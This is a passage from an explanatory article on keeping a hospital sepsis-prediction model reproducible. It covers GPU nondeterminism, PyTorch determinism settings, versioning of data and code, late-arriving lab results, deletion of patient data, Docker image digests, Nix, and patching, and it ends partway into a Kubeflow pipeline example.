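Yuan and colleagues traced the changes to near ties between tokens. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up. On another, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Most of the instability they found occurred with BF16, a 16-bit number format that stores only 7 bits of each number's fraction. With the 32-bit format FP32, which stores 23, only 2.2% of answers to the 500 problems diverged, compared with over 90% in BF16. FP32 takes about twice the memory and time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights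 in 16 bits but calculates in 32, and uses 34% less memory than full FP32.

Image models have the same weakness. In *Reproducible by Seed?* (November 2026), Conde, Qi and colleagues used six models to generate images from fixed prompts and seeds, first one at a time and then in batches. Exact repeats of a run matched bit for bit, but putting the same request in a batch changed nearly every image. The size of the change depended heavily on the model and the number format. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, FLUX 3 Klein scored about 0.999 in a 16-bit format and Emu3.5 scored 0.58. Batching did not affect HiDream-O1 in two formats, but its score fell to about 0.69 in a third. Most of the altered images were as good as the originals, but one model drew a scoreboard correctly when the request ran alone and with wrong digits when it ran in a batch.

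*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that some groups of batch sizes give identical outputs, so an engineer who compares only two sizes might wrongly conclude that a system is batch-invariant.

Deterministic kernels have moved from demonstrations into ordinary use. SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, gained a deterministic mode in September 2025. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of 50 trials each, which produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode.

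The Chinese company DeepSeek went further and made the kernels for both training and use deterministic and batch-invariant. Its engineers replaced NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library with their own. Where the backward pass of attention had used atomic adds, they gave each group of GPU cores a separate store for its partial sums and then added the stores in a fixed order. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overall slowdown as minimal and reports that determinism helps the engineers find the cause when training suddenly goes wrong. Yang and colleagues fixed the order of addition in 27 GPU kernels, and 19 ran within 10% of the speed of the unrestricted versions. The 20% slowdown from 2025 therefore seems to be a limitation of an early version that later work can reduce.

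These kernels usually guarantee identical results only on one type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports this limit in Thinking Machines Lab's kernels and describes work on a fast method that gives identical results across GPU types. A hospital that relies on a vendor's remote model cannot install these fixes itself, so it would have to get the guarantee from the vendor or run an open model on its own server.

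### What PyTorch's deterministic settings cover

The hospital's team controls the software that trains the sepsis model, but no single PyTorch setting removes every source of variation.

| Setting | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds for PyTorch, Python and NumPy | Starting weights, shuffling and other random choices | Generators in other libraries, and the order of GPU additions |
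| A seeding function for the data workers | Random choices made while preparing data | The effect of changing the number of workers |
| cuDNN benchmarking off | Which convolution routine runs | Variation inside that routine |
| Deterministic algorithms on | Operations that have a deterministic version | Other hardware and other PyTorch releases |

The last and broadest setting replaces nondeterministic operations with deterministic ones where they exist and stops the program with an error where they don't, according to PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms*. Calculating a running total of fractional numbers on a GPU is one operation that causes this error. If the hospital's model calculates a patient's cumulative fluid intake that way, the team has to rewrite the step or run it on an ordinary processor.

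An error is inconvenient, but it identifies the operation that would have varied. Developers can ask for a warning instead, and the program then continues with the nondeterministic version. The warning for the fast attention routines appears only once, so a team could easily miss it in a long log and believe the run was deterministic.

Even with every determinism setting on, PyTorch guarantees the same output only on the same software and hardware. This determinism is weaker than bitwise reproducibility, because results may still differ across releases, across platforms, and between CPUs and GPUs.

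Deterministic operations are often slower. In 2021, Summers and Dinneen put the slowdown at around 15% for cuDNN, but it depends on the model and the GPU, so the hospital would need to time its own training.

### Identical bits or a spread over seeds

The hospital's team can pay for identical bits, or it can let reruns differ and report how much the results vary over several seeds.

Rebuilding the January model bit for bit would give the inquiry a clear test. If the rebuilt model's hash matches the recorded one, nobody has to argue about how large a difference is acceptable. Deterministic reruns also make faults easier to find, because an engineer who changes one line of code knows that any new result comes from that line. Some health care rules favor deterministic models too.

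For a small model the slowdown hardly matters. If training takes two hours and happens four times a year, a 15% slowdown adds 18 minutes to each run. Keeping the old set-up is harder, because the team must be able to run January's libraries and driver on the same type of GPU in September, even though the IT department may have installed security updates since.

Training with several seeds shows how much of a result was due to chance. Suppose the team trains the model with 20 seeds on the January data and runs the March patient's readings through all 20 models. If 18 of them score the patient below 0.30, the hospital's method usually produces a model that misses this patient. If only three do, the hospital happened to deploy one of the few models that miss the patient, which an exact rerun would never have revealed. Yuan and colleagues also recommend that researchers who have the resources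 run a language model several times and report the average with error bars.

Running more seeds gives a more precise estimate of how much the results vary. If the results follow a normal curve, the relative uncertainty in a standard deviation from n runs is roughly 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is about 35% for five runs and 16% for twenty. The team should also choose the seeds, and decide which model it will deploy, before it sees the test results. If it trains 20 models and reports the best test AUC, part of that figure is due to chance.

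Averaging the predictions from the same 20 runs could also make the scores steadier. In Summers and Dinneen's tests on image models, two single models disagreed on 10.7% of images, compared with 4.1% for two averages of five models and 2.0% for two averages of twenty. The hospital would then have to store and run every model in the group.

A team can combine the two approaches by running a deterministic pipeline once for each seed on a recorded list. If determinism adds 15% to the running time, 20 runs take as long as 23 ordinary ones, or 46 hours of GPU time at two hours per ordinary run. That is a modest expense for a model used to decide when to alert a nurse, so the hospital should probably do both. Few organizations could afford to train a large language model 20 times. For the remote model that reads the nurses' notes, the hospital can at least send the same sample of notes several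 times, at busy and quiet hours, and count how often the answer changes.

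## Keeping versions of data, code, settings and models

Every rerun described so far needs the January inputs. The hospital will have them in September only if it saved each one as a version, an unchanging copy that people can retrieve at a fixed address.

A file name such as "final_v2" can be used to find a file, but anyone can save new contents under that name. Petrov, in *A Shared Vision for the Future of DVC*, recalls data scientists who had files called data_final_v3_really_final.zip. A backup keeps the same contents, at least until the system overwrites it, but it is a copy of a whole disk on a certain night. It can restore the hospital's files after a failure, but it does not show which files the January run read, and it misses any state that existed only between two nightly backups.

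### How Git identifies a state

Most software teams keep their code in Git, a program that computes each address from the contents. Git's manual shows how it does so in three steps:

1. Git puts a short header with the type and size in front of a file's contents and computes a 40-character hash of the whole, using a formula called SHA-1. It stores the contents under that hash as a "blob". A file containing "version 1" gets a hash that begins 83baae, and "version 2" gets one that begins 1f7a7a.
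2. For each folder, Git writes a "tree", which lists the name of every file and subfolder next to its hash. Git then hashes the list.
3. For each saved state, Git writes a "commit", which contains the hash of the top folder's tree, the hash of the previous commit, the author, the time and a message. Git hashes this too.

In the manual's example, the first file belongs to tree d8329f, the tree belongs to commit fdf4fc, and the next commit, cac0ca, contains the hash fdf4fc. Changing one letter of the first file would change its hash and the hashes of the tree and both commits. A single commit hash therefore identifies the exact contents of every file in the project and the whole history before it.

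If the record of the January run includes a commit hash, the team can retrieve the exact code it used. But the author's name in a commit comes from the user's own Git settings, so it is weak evidence of who wrote the code. Git also doesn't record uncommitted edits, so the pipeline should not start while the code contains any.

### Datasets too large for Git

Git normally copies a project's whole history to every developer's computer, which is unsuitable for 40 gigabytes of patient records. DVC, an open-source tool, keeps the data outside Git and creates a small pointer file for Git to track. When the team adds the January extract, DVC computes the file's 32-character MD5 hash and stores the file in a cache under that hash. The pointer file holds the hash and the file's path. Once the team commits the pointer file, the commit hash identifies the exact version of the data as well as the code.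 For a folder, DVC lists the files with their hashes and hashes the list, much as Git does with a tree.

DVC's *Internal Directories and Files* also describes a log of steps that DVC has already run. If a step's inputs, settings and command are unchanged, DVC by default reuses the saved output, assuming that the step is deterministic. A team that tries to rerun the January training this way may get the saved January model back. The hashes would match even though the training had not been repeated, so the team should switch this feature off for an inquiry.

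MD5 and SHA-1 detect accidental changes reliably but are weaker against fraud. In 2004, researchers found a way to make two different files with the same MD5 hash, and in 2017 others did the same for SHA-1. Someone who prepared two such datasets in advance could swap one for the other without changing the hash. The hospital can detect the swap if it also records a SHA-256 hash.

lakeFS applies Git's ideas to an object store, the bulk file storage that cloud companies rent out. A commit in lakeFS fixes every file in a repository, and its ID is a hash of the contents. A branch is a pointer to a commit, together with any changes that nobody has committed yet, so creating one copies no data. An analyst can open a branch of the January data and try another cleaning rule without touching the original.

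Apache Iceberg and Delta Lake keep versions of tables. Each stores a table as many data files plus a record of which files make up the current state. A write produces a new state, which Iceberg calls a snapshot and Delta Lake calls a version, and leaves the old files in place for a while. While those files remain, users can query the table as it was earlier, a feature called time travel.

| Tool | Address of a state | Default retention | Maintainer and current state |
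|---|---|---|---|
| DVC | Hash in a pointer file | Until someone clears the cache | lakeFS, since November 2025 |
| lakeFS | Commit ID | All committed files, for ever | The company of the same name; open-source and paid versions |
| Apache Iceberg | Snapshot ID or tag | Depends on the clean-up settings | Apache Software Foundation; version 1.11.0, May 2026 |
| Delta Lake | Version number or time | 7 days for data files, 30 for the history | Linux Foundation; version 4.4.0, August 2026 |

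lakeFS (2025) bought the DVC project from its original developer, Iterative. DVC's announcement to users promised that it would stay open source under the same license and remain a separate project, with lakeFS's engineers maintaining it. Iceberg's file format is still changing. According to Martin (2026), in *Apache Iceberg v4*, the May release fully implements the third version of the format, and the project is discussing a fourth.

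The hospital could easily lose table versions it needs, because the default retention period is short. By default, Delta Lake's VACUUM command deletes data files that the current table no longer uses once they are seven days old. Delta Lake's *Table utility commands* notes that the command does not run automatically, but Databricks, the company that created Delta Lake, runs it automatically on some tables. Since release 18.0 of its software, Databricks has also blocked queries for versions older than the retention limit. Databricks' *Work with table history* suggests time travel (querying earlier versions of a table) for audits in regulated industries, but advises against using it as a long-term archive. With the default settings, the January data could be gone by February, and the record of who changed the table would be deleted soon afterwards.

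Iceberg also deletes old snapshots. AWS's *IcebergRetentionConfiguration* keeps them for five days unless the user or the table specifies another period. But users can attach a tag to a chosen snapshot, and by default the tag never expires. Apache Iceberg's *Branching and Tagging* recommends tags for audits. The hospital could tag the snapshot used for each retraining and let the others expire. In Delta Lake, it would have to lengthen both retention periods or make a full copy of the data. A "shallow clone" would not be enough, because its data files remain in the original table's folder.

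Table tools also reorganize files without changing any records. In an example from Delta Lake's documentation, a clean-up command merges two files into one. The table still holds the same three people, but a hash of its files would change. To check only whether the records have changed, the hospital should export the rows in a fixed order and format and hash the result.

### What the hospital has to fix

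To rebuild the sepsis model, the team needs the January version of ten things.

| Item | What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw extract | The rows as the query returned them | Later corrections change the data |
| Cohort query | The rule that selects patients, with its dates | Different patients qualify |
| Labels | Who had sepsis, and by which definition | Revised diagnoses change the right answers |
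| Train-test split | The list of patients in each group | Training patients end up in the test group |
| Features | The computed values and the code that made them | A new formula changes the model's inputs |
| Settings | Training options and the alert threshold | The same data train a different model |
| Seed | One number for each random generator | Starting weights and shuffling change |
| Code | The Git commit | A later version runs instead |
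| Environment | The container image, driver version and GPU model | Arithmetic or library behavior changes |
| Base model | The weights file, if training began from an existing network | Training starts from a different point |

Saving the random seed does not replace saving the list of patients in each group of the split, because one extra row near the top of the data can move many patients from one group to the other, even if the seed stays the same.

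The definition of the label needs its own version because teams revise it. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto that first tried to predict which heart patients would die or receive a transplant. The team then realized that every transplant patient had already been on a waiting list, so the prediction would have come too late to be useful. It changed the label to death or joining the waiting list. Anyone using a saved data extract from that project would need the definition in use at the time to know which outcome the label recorded.

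The Toronto team finalizes the cohort, labels and data before experimenting. When clinicians approve a model, the team saves its code, settings and artifacts in Git and secure cloud storage. The code that computes features has its own version numbers because several projects share it.

The sepsis team could also list the ten items and their hashes in a single file, called a manifest. The manifest's own hash then identifies all of January's inputs, just as the hash of a Git tree identifies the contents of a folder. If a rerun fails, comparing its manifest with January's shows which inputs differ.

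### A laboratory result that arrives late

A saved query is not enough to recover a cohort, the group of patients included in a training run. Suppose the hospital selects patients with a positive blood culture. This test tries to grow bacteria from a blood sample, and the result takes days. On the evening of March 31, the team prepares for the April retraining by running the query on samples taken from January to March. For simplicity, this example considers only three patients.

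| Patient | Sample taken | Result entered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 10 | March 12 | Positive |
| B | March 29 | April 2 | Positive |
| C | March 20 | March 22 | Positive |
| C, corrected | March 20 | May 6 | Contaminated sample, not an infection |

On March 31, the query returns patients A and C. In September, the same query returns A and B, because B's result has arrived and the laboratory has corrected C's. Each cohort contains two patients, so a team that compared only the totals would miss the difference.

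The date of the sample is the event time, when something happened to the patient. The date of the result is the entry time, when the record system received the information. The September query went wrong because it filtered only on event time. If the system keeps both, the team can ask for the cohort as the hospital knew it at a cutoff K:

1. Take the samples with an event time from January 1 to March 31.
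2. For each sample, ignore every row with an entry time after K, and keep the latest of the rest.
3. Include the patient if that row is positive.

With K set to the end of March 31, the query returns A and C again, even when run in September. With K set to September 15, it returns A and B. An inquiry needs the March cohort, while a team building a better model would want the September one.

This works only if staff add corrections as new rows. If the laboratory had overwritten C's result in May, the first query would return A alone. The computer should also set the entry time, so that nobody can backdate a result. The hospital has good reason to keep both the two timestamps and a saved extract. The extract depends on neither condition but captures only the moment when the team made it, whereas the timestamps allow a query for any moment.

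Entry time also matters when investigators review a single patient's case. Suppose a nurse took the March patient's blood at 19:10, the model calculated the score of 0.24 at 20:00, and the laboratory entered a high lactate result at 20:40. An investigator who sees only the sample time could wrongly conclude that the result was already in the system at 20:00 and that the model failed to account for it.

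The same mistake can happen in training. Yan and colleagues note that vital signs often have one timestamp for the measurement and another for its entry into the record. They recommend using the entry time, because a model cannot use a value before someone enters it. A pipeline that used the measurement time would train and test the model on values that had not yet been entered. This is a form of data leakage, which makes a model look better in testing than it will be in use.

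Some hospitals need a third timestamp. In Toronto, a daily batch updates the central data store, so a model that reads from the store could receive a value many hours after a nurse entered it.

### What a model registry stores

The model registry connects a finished model with its lineage, the record of which data, code, settings and environment produced it. It does this through a link to the run that made the model. The entry for the January model should hold that link, along with the version number, the model file and its hash, the test report, the alert threshold, the dates on which the model's status changed and the name of the person who approved it.

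To repeat a score from raw patient data, the ward server needs the code that turns laboratory values into features as well as the model file. The Toronto team therefore registers every component of the prediction software in Microsoft Azure registries, which track versions and lineage automatically.

The threshold belongs in the entry because a small change can affect patients. Yan and colleagues illustrate the figures they show clinicians with a hypothetical model and 930 cases over ten months. Lowering the threshold from 0.192 to 0.182 increases the number of alerts from 494 to 520, and the number of true cases found from 154 to 162 out of 205. Investigators who had the right model but the wrong threshold could draw the wrong conclusion about eight patients.

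A status such as "production" moves from one model to the next. In March it pointed to the January model, and in September it points to the July model. If the ward server's log records only that the "production" model gave the score, investigators have to work out from the status dates which model that was. Logging the model's version number or hash avoids this.

### Keeping data for reruns and deleting it on request

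Versioning tools preserve old data, but privacy rules may require a hospital to delete it when a patient asks or on a date set by a retention schedule. Other rules require hospitals to keep some records for years.

Deleting a patient's records from the current table leaves them in earlier versions. In lakeFS, a deleted file stays readable through previous commits until a clean-up job removes it. The job cannot remove a file that is still in the latest state of any branch, so a forgotten branch can keep the file indefinitely. Databricks' *Remove unused data files with vacuum* warns that old data files can likewise contain records that users have deleted.

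The clean-up can also remove too much. If a patient's record is in a file with 50,000 others, deleting the file removes all of them from the old version. According to lakeFS's *Garbage Collection*, the commit remains, but trying to read the file returns the error "410 Gone". To delete only one patient's record, the hospital has to write a new file without it and document why the new file differs from the old one.

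If the hospital deletes the whole January extract and keeps only its hash, it can still use the hash to identify a copy that turns up on a contractor's server, but nobody can recover the records or retrain the model from the hash. The hash also does not prove that the January run used the data, or that the hash itself dates from January, since someone could compute it in September and label it "January".

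If a hospital deletes one patient's record from a file of 60,000, the file's hash changes, and the hospital can no longer use the old hash to check that the other 59,999 records are intact. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, solves this. The software hashes each record separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. The hospital can delete a record but keep its hash, and anyone with that hash and the remaining records can still recompute the root.

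Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, build a hash tree from logs of how a pipeline used each training example. They publish only the root, on a blockchain, a shared ledger in which later changes are detectable. To check one entry among a million, an auditor needs only that entry and about 20 hashes. The check shows that the entry has not changed since they published the root. An entry that was false at the start would also pass, so Chen and colleagues go too far when they describe the result as evidence that nobody can deny.

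Their system also replaces each person's identifier with its SHA-256 hash, which alone does not make the person anonymous. If a hospital uses eight-digit patient numbers, an ordinary computer can hash all 100 million possibilities within minutes and look for a match. The usual defense is to add a long, secret random value to each record before hashing it. When the hospital deletes the record, it deletes the random value too, and guessing no longer works.

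None of the hospital's options fully allows both exact reruns and the removal of patients' data on request. The hospital can keep the full extract under strict access rules until a fixed date, which allows exact reruns until then but may conflict with a patient's request. It can instead remove patients' data when they ask, but it should then expect a rerun to produce a different neural network, since removing a patient is a much larger change than the single bit changed in Summers and Dinneen's experiment. Investigators would then have to compare results within a tolerance.

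The hospital can also encrypt each patient's records with a separate key and destroy that key if the patient requests deletion. The encrypted file and its hash stay the same, but whether this counts as deletion depends on the law. It can also remove names and patient numbers before training and save only that version. If it removes them afterward, the saved file will not match the one the model used. A rare combination of dates and diagnoses may still identify a patient, so removing names and numbers reduces the risk but does not end the conflict.

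The hospital would probably do best to train the sepsis model on an extract without names, keep the extract at least until the period for complaints about the model has passed, and log every removal. After the extract is gone, the hospital can keep the model file, the manifest, the root hash and the summary test results. With these, the inquiry could recalculate the March score from the patient's own readings, but could not repeat the training.

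### Models that a supplier controls

The hospital cannot hash the weights of the remote language model that reads the nurses' notes, so it identifies the model only by the name it sends with each request. A general name, like the "production" label in a registry, may point to a newer model from one day to the next. Many suppliers also offer dated names for particular releases. A dated name is better, but the hospital has to trust that the supplier doesn't change the model it refers to.

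The same limit applies if the hospital pays to adapt the supplier's model to its own notes. The hospital can keep the training examples and settings, but the adapted weights usually stay with the supplier, and the hospital can lose access to them when the supplier withdraws the base model.

The hospital can control its own side of the exchange, so for every request it should save the model name, the time, the full instructions and input, the settings, the answer and any version identifier that the supplier returns. The saved answers contain patient data, so the retention problem applies to them too.

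The hospital can also check for unannounced changes by regularly sending the model a fixed set of test notes, preferably invented ones. Suppose it sends 200 notes every week, and repeated runs normally disagree on about four of them because of the batching effects described earlier. If 15 answers change one week, that is very unlikely to be chance, and the hospital should ask the supplier about it. A week with four changes does not prove that the model is the same, because an update might affect only kinds of notes that the test set lacks.

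A contract can require the supplier to give notice of changes and to keep a release available for a stated period. If the hospital needs to be able to repeat this step for years, an open model is safer because the hospital can download its weights, hash them and store them with the other January inputs. The hospital would then have to run and maintain the model itself, and the model may be less accurate on the notes.

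## What a container fixes and what it leaves open

Of the ten items the hospital has to save, the environment is the hardest to describe in writing. The sepsis model's training code uses PyTorch, which uses dozens of other libraries, each with its own version. A container image stores the installed files themselves, so nobody has to reconstruct them from a description. If the hospital runs January's image in September, the training code uses the same libraries, although the machine running it may have changed.

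### Images, tags and digests

A container is a running program that can access an image's files instead of the host machine's. Docker, from the company of the same name, is the best-known software for making images and running containers.

An image consists of layers, each recording the files that one build step added, changed or deleted, so ten images with the same Python installation can share a single copy of it. Deleting a file in a later layer only hides it. If a developer copies the January extract into an image and deletes it two steps later, anyone who unpacks the earlier layer can still read the patients' records. Docker's *Building best practices* demonstrates the effect with a user name that remains readable after a later step removes it. The hospital can keep the extract out of the image by listing it in a file called .dockerignore.

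A registry, such as the public Docker Hub, is a server that stores images. Users request an image by its name and either a tag or a digest. A tag is a readable label, such as "3.12" or "latest". A digest is a hash, usually SHA-256, much like a Git commit hash. Under the Open Container Initiative (OCI) image specification, every image has a manifest, a short file that lists the digests of the image's layers and configuration file. The manifest's hash is the digest of the whole image, so anyone who downloads an image can check it by recomputing the digest.

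A tag is an entry in the registry that points to a digest, and the publisher can change it to point to a different one. In Docker's example, the tag "3.21" for Alpine, a small version of Linux, might point to release 3.21.1 today and to 3.21.4 three months later. Publishers move tags so that users get fixes without asking for them.

Attackers can move tags too. On April 22, 2026, someone with stolen credentials overwrote five existing tags of KICS, a security scanner, with malicious images, according to Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026). Users who requested one of those tags could have received a malicious image, which they would have avoided by requesting an earlier digest.

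Docker Hub can be set to refuse such changes, but the setting may interrupt a release. *Docker Hub Immutable Tags* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a case in which Docker Hub refused a further tag after the version tags had already been published. The publishing job stopped before the step that would have signed the image, so the image remained public without a signature.

A digest doesn't identify who built the image, as Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* points out, which is partly why signatures exist. Two machines can also get different files from the same digest, because publishers often group images for several types of processor under an index with its own digest, and Docker picks the image that suits the machine. The hospital should therefore record the digest of the specific image it ran.

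### A five-line Dockerfile

A Dockerfile is the list of instructions from which Docker builds an image. The hospital's might look like this:

```
FROM python:3.12-slim
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y libgomp1
COPY requirements.txt train.py /app/
RUN pip install -r /app/requirements.txt
CMD ["python", "/app/train.py"]
```

| Line | What it does | Does the result depend on the build date? |
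|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts from a published Python image | Yes, because the publisher can move the tag |
| 2 | Installs a system library | Yes, because it takes the version on offer that day |
| 3 | Copies the package list and the training code | No, if both files come from the recorded Git commit |
| 4 | Installs the Python packages on the list | Yes, unless the list fixes every version |
| 5 | Sets the command that starts the training | No |

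Developers can pin a dependency by specifying its exact version. In this file, the team would add a digest to line 1, a version number to line 2, and a list of exact versions for line 4. The list has to include packages the team didn't request by name. For example, pandas, a library for tables, needs NumPy. If the list pins pandas but omits NumPy, the installer chooses a compatible version of NumPy on the day of the build.

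Docker's build cache can hide the fact that a Dockerfile no longer produces the same image. When a line in the Dockerfile and everything before it are unchanged, Docker may reuse a saved layer. A team that rebuilds its January image in September on the same machine could therefore get January's packages, while a new machine would install September's. To test whether the Dockerfile still works, the team should turn off the cache and make Docker check for a new base image, which are separate options.

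### What stays outside the image

Even a perfectly preserved image depends on the machine that runs it and on anything the program contacts. Containers use the host's kernel (the core of its operating system) and its GPU driver.

| Outside the image | How it can affect a rerun | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|---|
| Host kernel | Old software may behave differently or fail | Record the version |
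| GPU driver | An update can change rounding | Record the version and keep the installer |
| Processor and GPU | Rounding differs, and old libraries may not support new chips | Record the models |
| Clock | Code that uses today's date calculates different ages | Pass the date in as a setting |
| Network services | The remote language model may answer differently or be gone | Save its answers |
| External data | The live record system returns different rows | Read from the saved extract |

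Some images cannot run without particular hardware. *Analysis and Improvement of Heterogeneous Hardware Support in Docker Images*, a 2021 paper, proposes adding extra labels to each image so that users can check beforehand whether it is likely to fail on their machine.

In *The Impact of Hardware Variability on Applications Packaged with Docker and Guix*, Vila, Medernach and colleagues (2024) used nine models of processor to run the same packaged program, which aligns brain scans with one another. Changing the processor shifted the program's results by 0.1 mm on average and by 0.5 mm at most.

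Le Bartz Lyan, Temple and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Variability in Neuroimaging Analysis Pipelines with Software Product Lines*, ran three brain-imaging pipelines in containers and changed one component at a time, swapping software versions and moving between Intel, AMD and Apple processors. Values in the images differed by 0.00006 to 0.01. The researchers considered these differences small, but left it to specialists to decide whether they could matter in sensitive regions of the brain.

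Both results are more reassuring for scoring patients than for training. When the hospital runs a saved model on another processor, a rounding difference passes through only one calculation and will probably stay small, but training can amplify it.

### Rerunning an image and rebuilding it

A hospital can rerun an image by fetching the stored files and starting the program. Rebuilding the image means following the Dockerfile again and downloading whatever the publishers offer that day. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) quotes papers that promise the same environment from either the image or the Dockerfile, and finds that few such claims rest on evidence.

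They tested the claim on 5,298 image builds that had succeeded on the code-hosting site GitHub between July and October 2023. Less than two years later, 3,836 of them, or 72%, still built. A missing base image explained only 43 of the failures. The sample left out builds that relied on certain steps outside Docker. Those builds are probably harder to repeat, so the rate for all projects may be lower.

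None of the rebuilt images had the same hash as the original. This is weak evidence that the software had changed, because images store timestamps and none of the projects had used Docker's setting for keeping them constant. So Malka and colleagues also compared the installed packages in 1,096 pairs of old and new images. In a version number such as 2.4.1, the 2 is the major version and the 4 is the minor version.

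| What matched between the old and new image | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every package, with identical versions | 70 | 6% |
| Every package, to the minor version | 271 | 25% |
| Every package, to the major version | 406 | 37% |
| The set of packages, whatever their versions | 573 | 52% |

In half of the images, at least 22.6% of packages had a different version, and almost half of the images had gained or lost at least one package. If a hospital keeps only its Dockerfile, a rebuilt image will probably contain different software, and the rebuild may fail.

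Keeping the image instead works only if it remains available. Malka and colleagues found where 3,620 of the original images had been uploaded, but 2,079 of those were no longer there. The hospital should store its own copy of every image it uses, including base images, and not rely on a public registry.

Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, built each Dockerfile twice on the same system, with almost no time between builds. Of 2,000 GitHub repositories, 1,123 (56%) gave a buildable image. That figure is not comparable with the 72%, because Malka and colleagues started with builds known to have worked before. Only 30 of the 1,123 Dockerfiles (2.7%) produced identical images by default. Fixing the timestamps made another 209 match, but 884 still differed.

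Leftover files caused many of the remaining differences. Of the 954 comparisons Solarin examined, 43% showed different system logs and 37% showed different caches or small databases. Such files seldom affect what a program calculates. When Solarin rebuilt an official image for the Go programming language, three of the five layers matched the published ones, and one of the other two differed in size by two bytes.

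When the hospital reruns its own pipeline, comparing package versions is therefore more informative than comparing image hashes. The hash is more useful to an outside auditor. If the auditor rebuilds the image from the Dockerfile and gets the same hash, the stored image must have the contents that the Dockerfile produces. If the hashes differ, the auditor has to examine the differences between the images or trust the hospital about where the stored image came from.

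### How far pinning helps

Version pinning, the usual advice, has a modest measured benefit. Malka and colleagues checked which common recommendations each Dockerfile followed, including several on pinning. Together, the recommendations accounted for about 5% of the variation in whether an image still built and 12% of the variation in how many packages kept their exact version. Some pinning rules were associated with worse results, by less than three percentage points. One possible reason is that package servers delete old releases, so a request for an exact version can fail where a request for any version would succeed.

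Dockerfiles written by experts did better. Malka and colleagues rebuilt 106 of 121 official Docker images from 2023, or 88%. The experts may have taken more care in other ways, so pinning may not explain the difference.

Solarin presents a short Dockerfile that produces identical images after four changes, including a digest for the base image and an exact version of Flask, a web library. But the Dockerfile doesn't fix the versions of the libraries Flask depends on, so a build a year later might produce a different image, even though two builds on the same afternoon match.

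### What Nix adds

Functional package managers take pinning much further. The best known is Nix, and Guix works on similar principles. Nix treats a package as the output of a function whose inputs are the source code, the build instructions and every other package it needs. It computes a hash from these inputs and includes the hash in the name of the folder that holds the result. A new version of any input, even an indirect one, produces a different folder, so old and new versions can exist side by side. Nix also builds each package in a closed environment, where the build cannot use a library that the instructions don't mention.

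In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) repeated 709,816 package builds from 17 dates between 2017 and 2023. More than 99% still succeeded. Apart from a dip in 2020, between 69% and 91% were bit-for-bit identical to the original, and that share rose over time.

The rate depends heavily on the programming language. For Python packages, which the hospital's model needs, it was 28% in December 2017. It fell to 6% in June 2020, because an update to Python's package installer had changed how the installer compiled files, and was 98% in April 2023. Packages for the language Haskell stayed at around 60%. About 15% of the mismatches that Malka and colleagues analyzed contained the date of the build.

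These rates depend on Nix's public cache surviving, since the tests took the source code and build tools from there. They are also per package, whereas the Docker studies' rates are per image. If an image contained 100 packages and each had an independent 98% chance of matching, all 100 would match only about 13% of the time. Every package would still have the right version, which was true of only 6% of the rebuilt Docker images.

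The hospital could keep using containers, because Nix can produce images that Docker runs, but its team would have to learn Nix's language and describe every dependency in it. A stored image is probably enough for reruns of a model that the hospital retrains four times a year. Nix becomes worth the effort if outsiders need to rebuild the software themselves.

### Security fixes for a frozen image

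A frozen image becomes less secure with age, because people keep discovering flaws in the software it contains. Docker acknowledges that pinning a base image to a digest opts out of automatic security fixes, and advises rebuilding images often. *Two-thirds of Docker Hub images contain critical vulnerabilities* (Davison, 2026) reports an analysis by the security company Kaspersky in which only one image in ten was fully up to date. Kaspersky sells software that scans containers, so it benefits from alarming figures, and a flaw in a library that a program never uses may be harmless. But the sepsis server handles patient data on the hospital's network, so leaving it unpatched for the sake of a future inquiry would be hard to defend.

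The hospital can keep one image as evidence and use another on the wards. It archives January's image under its digest and runs it only for an inquiry, on a machine without a network connection. The ward server runs a patched image with the same model file. The server's log should record the image digest next to the model version.

Before the patched image goes into use, the team runs a fixed set of past patient readings through both the archived and patched images and checks that the scores agree within a set tolerance. *A numerical variability approach to results stability tests*, a 2023 paper, derives such tolerances from the variation caused by the computer's own arithmetic. Vila and colleagues found that random rounding gives a practical estimate of the variation between processors. The hospital could run the archived image several times with random rounding, note the range of each score,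 and investigate any score from the patched image that falls outside its range.

It should also count changed alerts. Suppose none of 20,000 test scores moves by more than 0.001, but two rise from 0.2996 to 0.3002. Those two scores would now alert a nurse, so the clinical lead should know about them before approving the patch.

Storing patched images is less of a burden than testing and approving them. If each image takes 8 gigabytes and the hospital patches once a month, a year of images takes at most 96 gigabytes, and less if they share layers. Testing and approval might take half a day per patch, or six working days a year. The hospital also has to keep a machine with a GPU and driver that can still run the January image. Docker Scout can automate some of the routine work by proposing each new base image as a change to the Dockerfile, which leaves a dated record in Git.

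Testing also delays the patch. If attackers are already using a flaw, the hospital may have to install the patch after a brief check and finish the comparison later, or switch the model off until the test is complete. Switching it off is also risky on a ward that relies on the alerts, so the hospital should decide in advance who makes that choice.

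## How Kubeflow Pipelines and Airflow run, scale and repeat a workflow

To repeat January's run in September, the hospital needs an orchestrator to run the pipeline's steps in the right order, using the data, code and image it stored. Kubeflow Pipelines and Apache Airflow can both do this. Kubeflow Pipelines turns the pipeline's code into a fixed specification before a run starts. Airflow instead reads the code from files that the team may have edited since January, so a rerun repeats January's steps only if the team set Airflow up to allow it.

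### The sepsis pipeline in Kubeflow Pipelines

Kubeflow Pipelines runs on Kubernetes, which starts and manages containers on a group of machines called a cluster. A developer writes each step as a Python function and connects the steps in one more function. The hospital's version might look like this:

```
@dsl.pipeline(name="sepsis-retraining")
def sepsis(cutoff: str, data_version: str, seed: int):
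    raw = extract(cutoff=cutoff, data_version=data_version)
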